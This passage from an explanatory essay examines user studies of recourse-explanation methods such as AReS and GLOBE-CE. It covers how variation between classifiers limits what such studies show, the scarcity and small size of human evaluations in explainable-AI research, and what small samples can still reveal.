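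Results seem to vary a great deal between classifiers. Seven of the eight AReS readers in the GLOBE-CE study detected a bias in Black Box 1, but only one of them did in Black Box 2. In the 2020 study, AReS led the averages by 70 points with the hand-built rules, 44 with the neural network and zero with the logistic regression. Part of this spread comes from chance and from differences in how accurate the averages were, but an auditor's next classifier will differ in its own ways too.

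Suppose a study estimates the average gap between two displays from $m$ classifiers and $n$ people per group, each of whom judges one classifier. If the true gap varies between classifiers with a standard deviation of $\tau$, the standard error of the estimate (its typical distance from the truth) is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{m} + \frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

The first term shrinks only if the researchers test more classifiers, and the second only if they recruit more people. In the table, the detection rates are 90 and 20 percent and $\tau$ is 30 points. This value of $\tau$ is a guess, though not an extreme one given the results above.

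| Classifiers | People per group | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 34 points |
| 1 | 1,000 | 30 points |
| 10 | 10 | 18 points |
| 10 | 100 | 11 points |

To learn about classifiers in general, it is much better to show ten people ten different classifiers than to show a thousand people the same one. The ten would have to differ in the ways that real classifiers do, for example in which group is worse off, how large the gap is and whether the bias works through a proxy, rather than being ten versions of the same bail model.

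Some studies of individual counterfactuals already use many test items. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) drew 85 counterfactuals from three datasets and sorted them into 20 overlapping batches of twelve. Each participant rated one randomly chosen batch on qualities such as how understandable and satisfying the explanations were. The study did not ask about discrimination, but the same arrangement would work with recourse summaries of different classifiers. Warren and colleagues used eight test items for each of the five features in their drink-driving app. They warn that many earlier studies of counterfactuals used too few items, or too few people, to give confidence in their findings.

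The GLOBE-CE paper draws a stronger conclusion than its user studies support. Its introduction presents them as demonstrating that the method detects recourse biases more reliably than earlier methods. The evidence is one decision tree, for which the only difference was two extra columns, and one linear classifier, for which the difference in detection could be chance.

### Small and missing user tests are common

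The AReS and GLOBE-CE researchers did more than most in their field by testing their methods on users against an alternative, even if the comparisons were flawed. *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) reviewed 117 papers and found user studies in 36. Of the 100 papers that proposed a way of generating counterfactuals, 25 tested it on users and only seven compared it with another method.

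Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) report a much lower figure in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in a large database. Of these, 253 mentioned some kind of human testing in the title or abstract, and 128 had actually done any, or 0.7 percent of the total. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where the researchers work, Suh had expected 30 or 40 percent.

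The 0.7 percent figure is almost certainly too low. The search looked for phrases such as "user test" and "user evaluation" but not "user study", the term in the abstracts of both the AReS and GLOBE-CE papers. Neither abstract contains a phrase such as "explainable AI", so the search would have missed both papers. Suh and colleagues acknowledge that keyword searches are imprecise, but note that even a tenfold error would raise the share only to 7 percent. Their closer look at the 128 papers is more informative. Thirteen did not report how many people took part, and many asked participants to choose between the new method and an obviously worse alternative.

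User studies are often small, though usually larger than these two. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) reviewed 121 studies, 81 of which had fewer than 100 participants. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) found an average of 34.5 participants in healthcare, where researchers may need to recruit doctors. The quantitative studies in that review had between 3 and 223 participants.

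Few researchers explain how they chose their sample size. Peters and Carman found no justification for it in 88 percent of the 220 papers they reviewed, though they would have counted even a practical reason such as a limited budget. Papers that gave a justification tended to have larger samples. About two-thirds of the 220 drew conclusions about people or users in general, and 85 percent of those had not justified their sample size. Only 5 percent described their research as preliminary or exploratory. Rawal and Lakkaraju called their study a proof of concept in their reply to the reviewers, but not in the paper.

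Better studies would need more than larger samples. Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, analysed 607 papers with user studies and found that most could not be reproduced, did not discuss their limitations and lacked either a comparison with a baseline or a placebo explanation. A placebo explanation looks real but contains no useful information. In a recourse study, it could be a summary with the race headings shuffled, which would show how many people report a bias merely because they have seen rules sorted by race.

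### What small studies do well

A small study can reliably find a very large effect. It is also cheap and quick to run, and Peters and Carman note that researchers who only want to know whether at least some users understand an explanation have no need to generalise. A small study can also reveal that a tutorial is confusing before researchers recruit 150 people. In the GLOBE-CE study, the seven specialists who failed the check question provided this kind of warning.

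Small groups are good at revealing common misreadings too. If a share $q$ of readers misunderstand a display in some way, the chance that at least one of $n$ participants will do so is

$$1 - (1-q)^n$$

If three in ten readers would make a mistake, there is a 97 percent chance that at least one of ten participants will make it. The researchers then need to recognise it, and written answers help with that more than a count of "yes" and "no".

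Black Box 1 is the best example in the recourse studies of what a small sample can establish, since none of the eight AReS readers described its recourse bias correctly. The exact 95 percent confidence interval for none out of eight goes up to 37 percent, so even at the upper limit most people would get this wrong without the recourse costs and group shares. That is precise enough for designers to decide that a summary should include both.

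Samples this small are likely to miss rarer problems. A misreading that affects one reader in twenty has only a 40 percent chance of appearing in a group of ten, and if it does appear, it will look like one person's odd answer.
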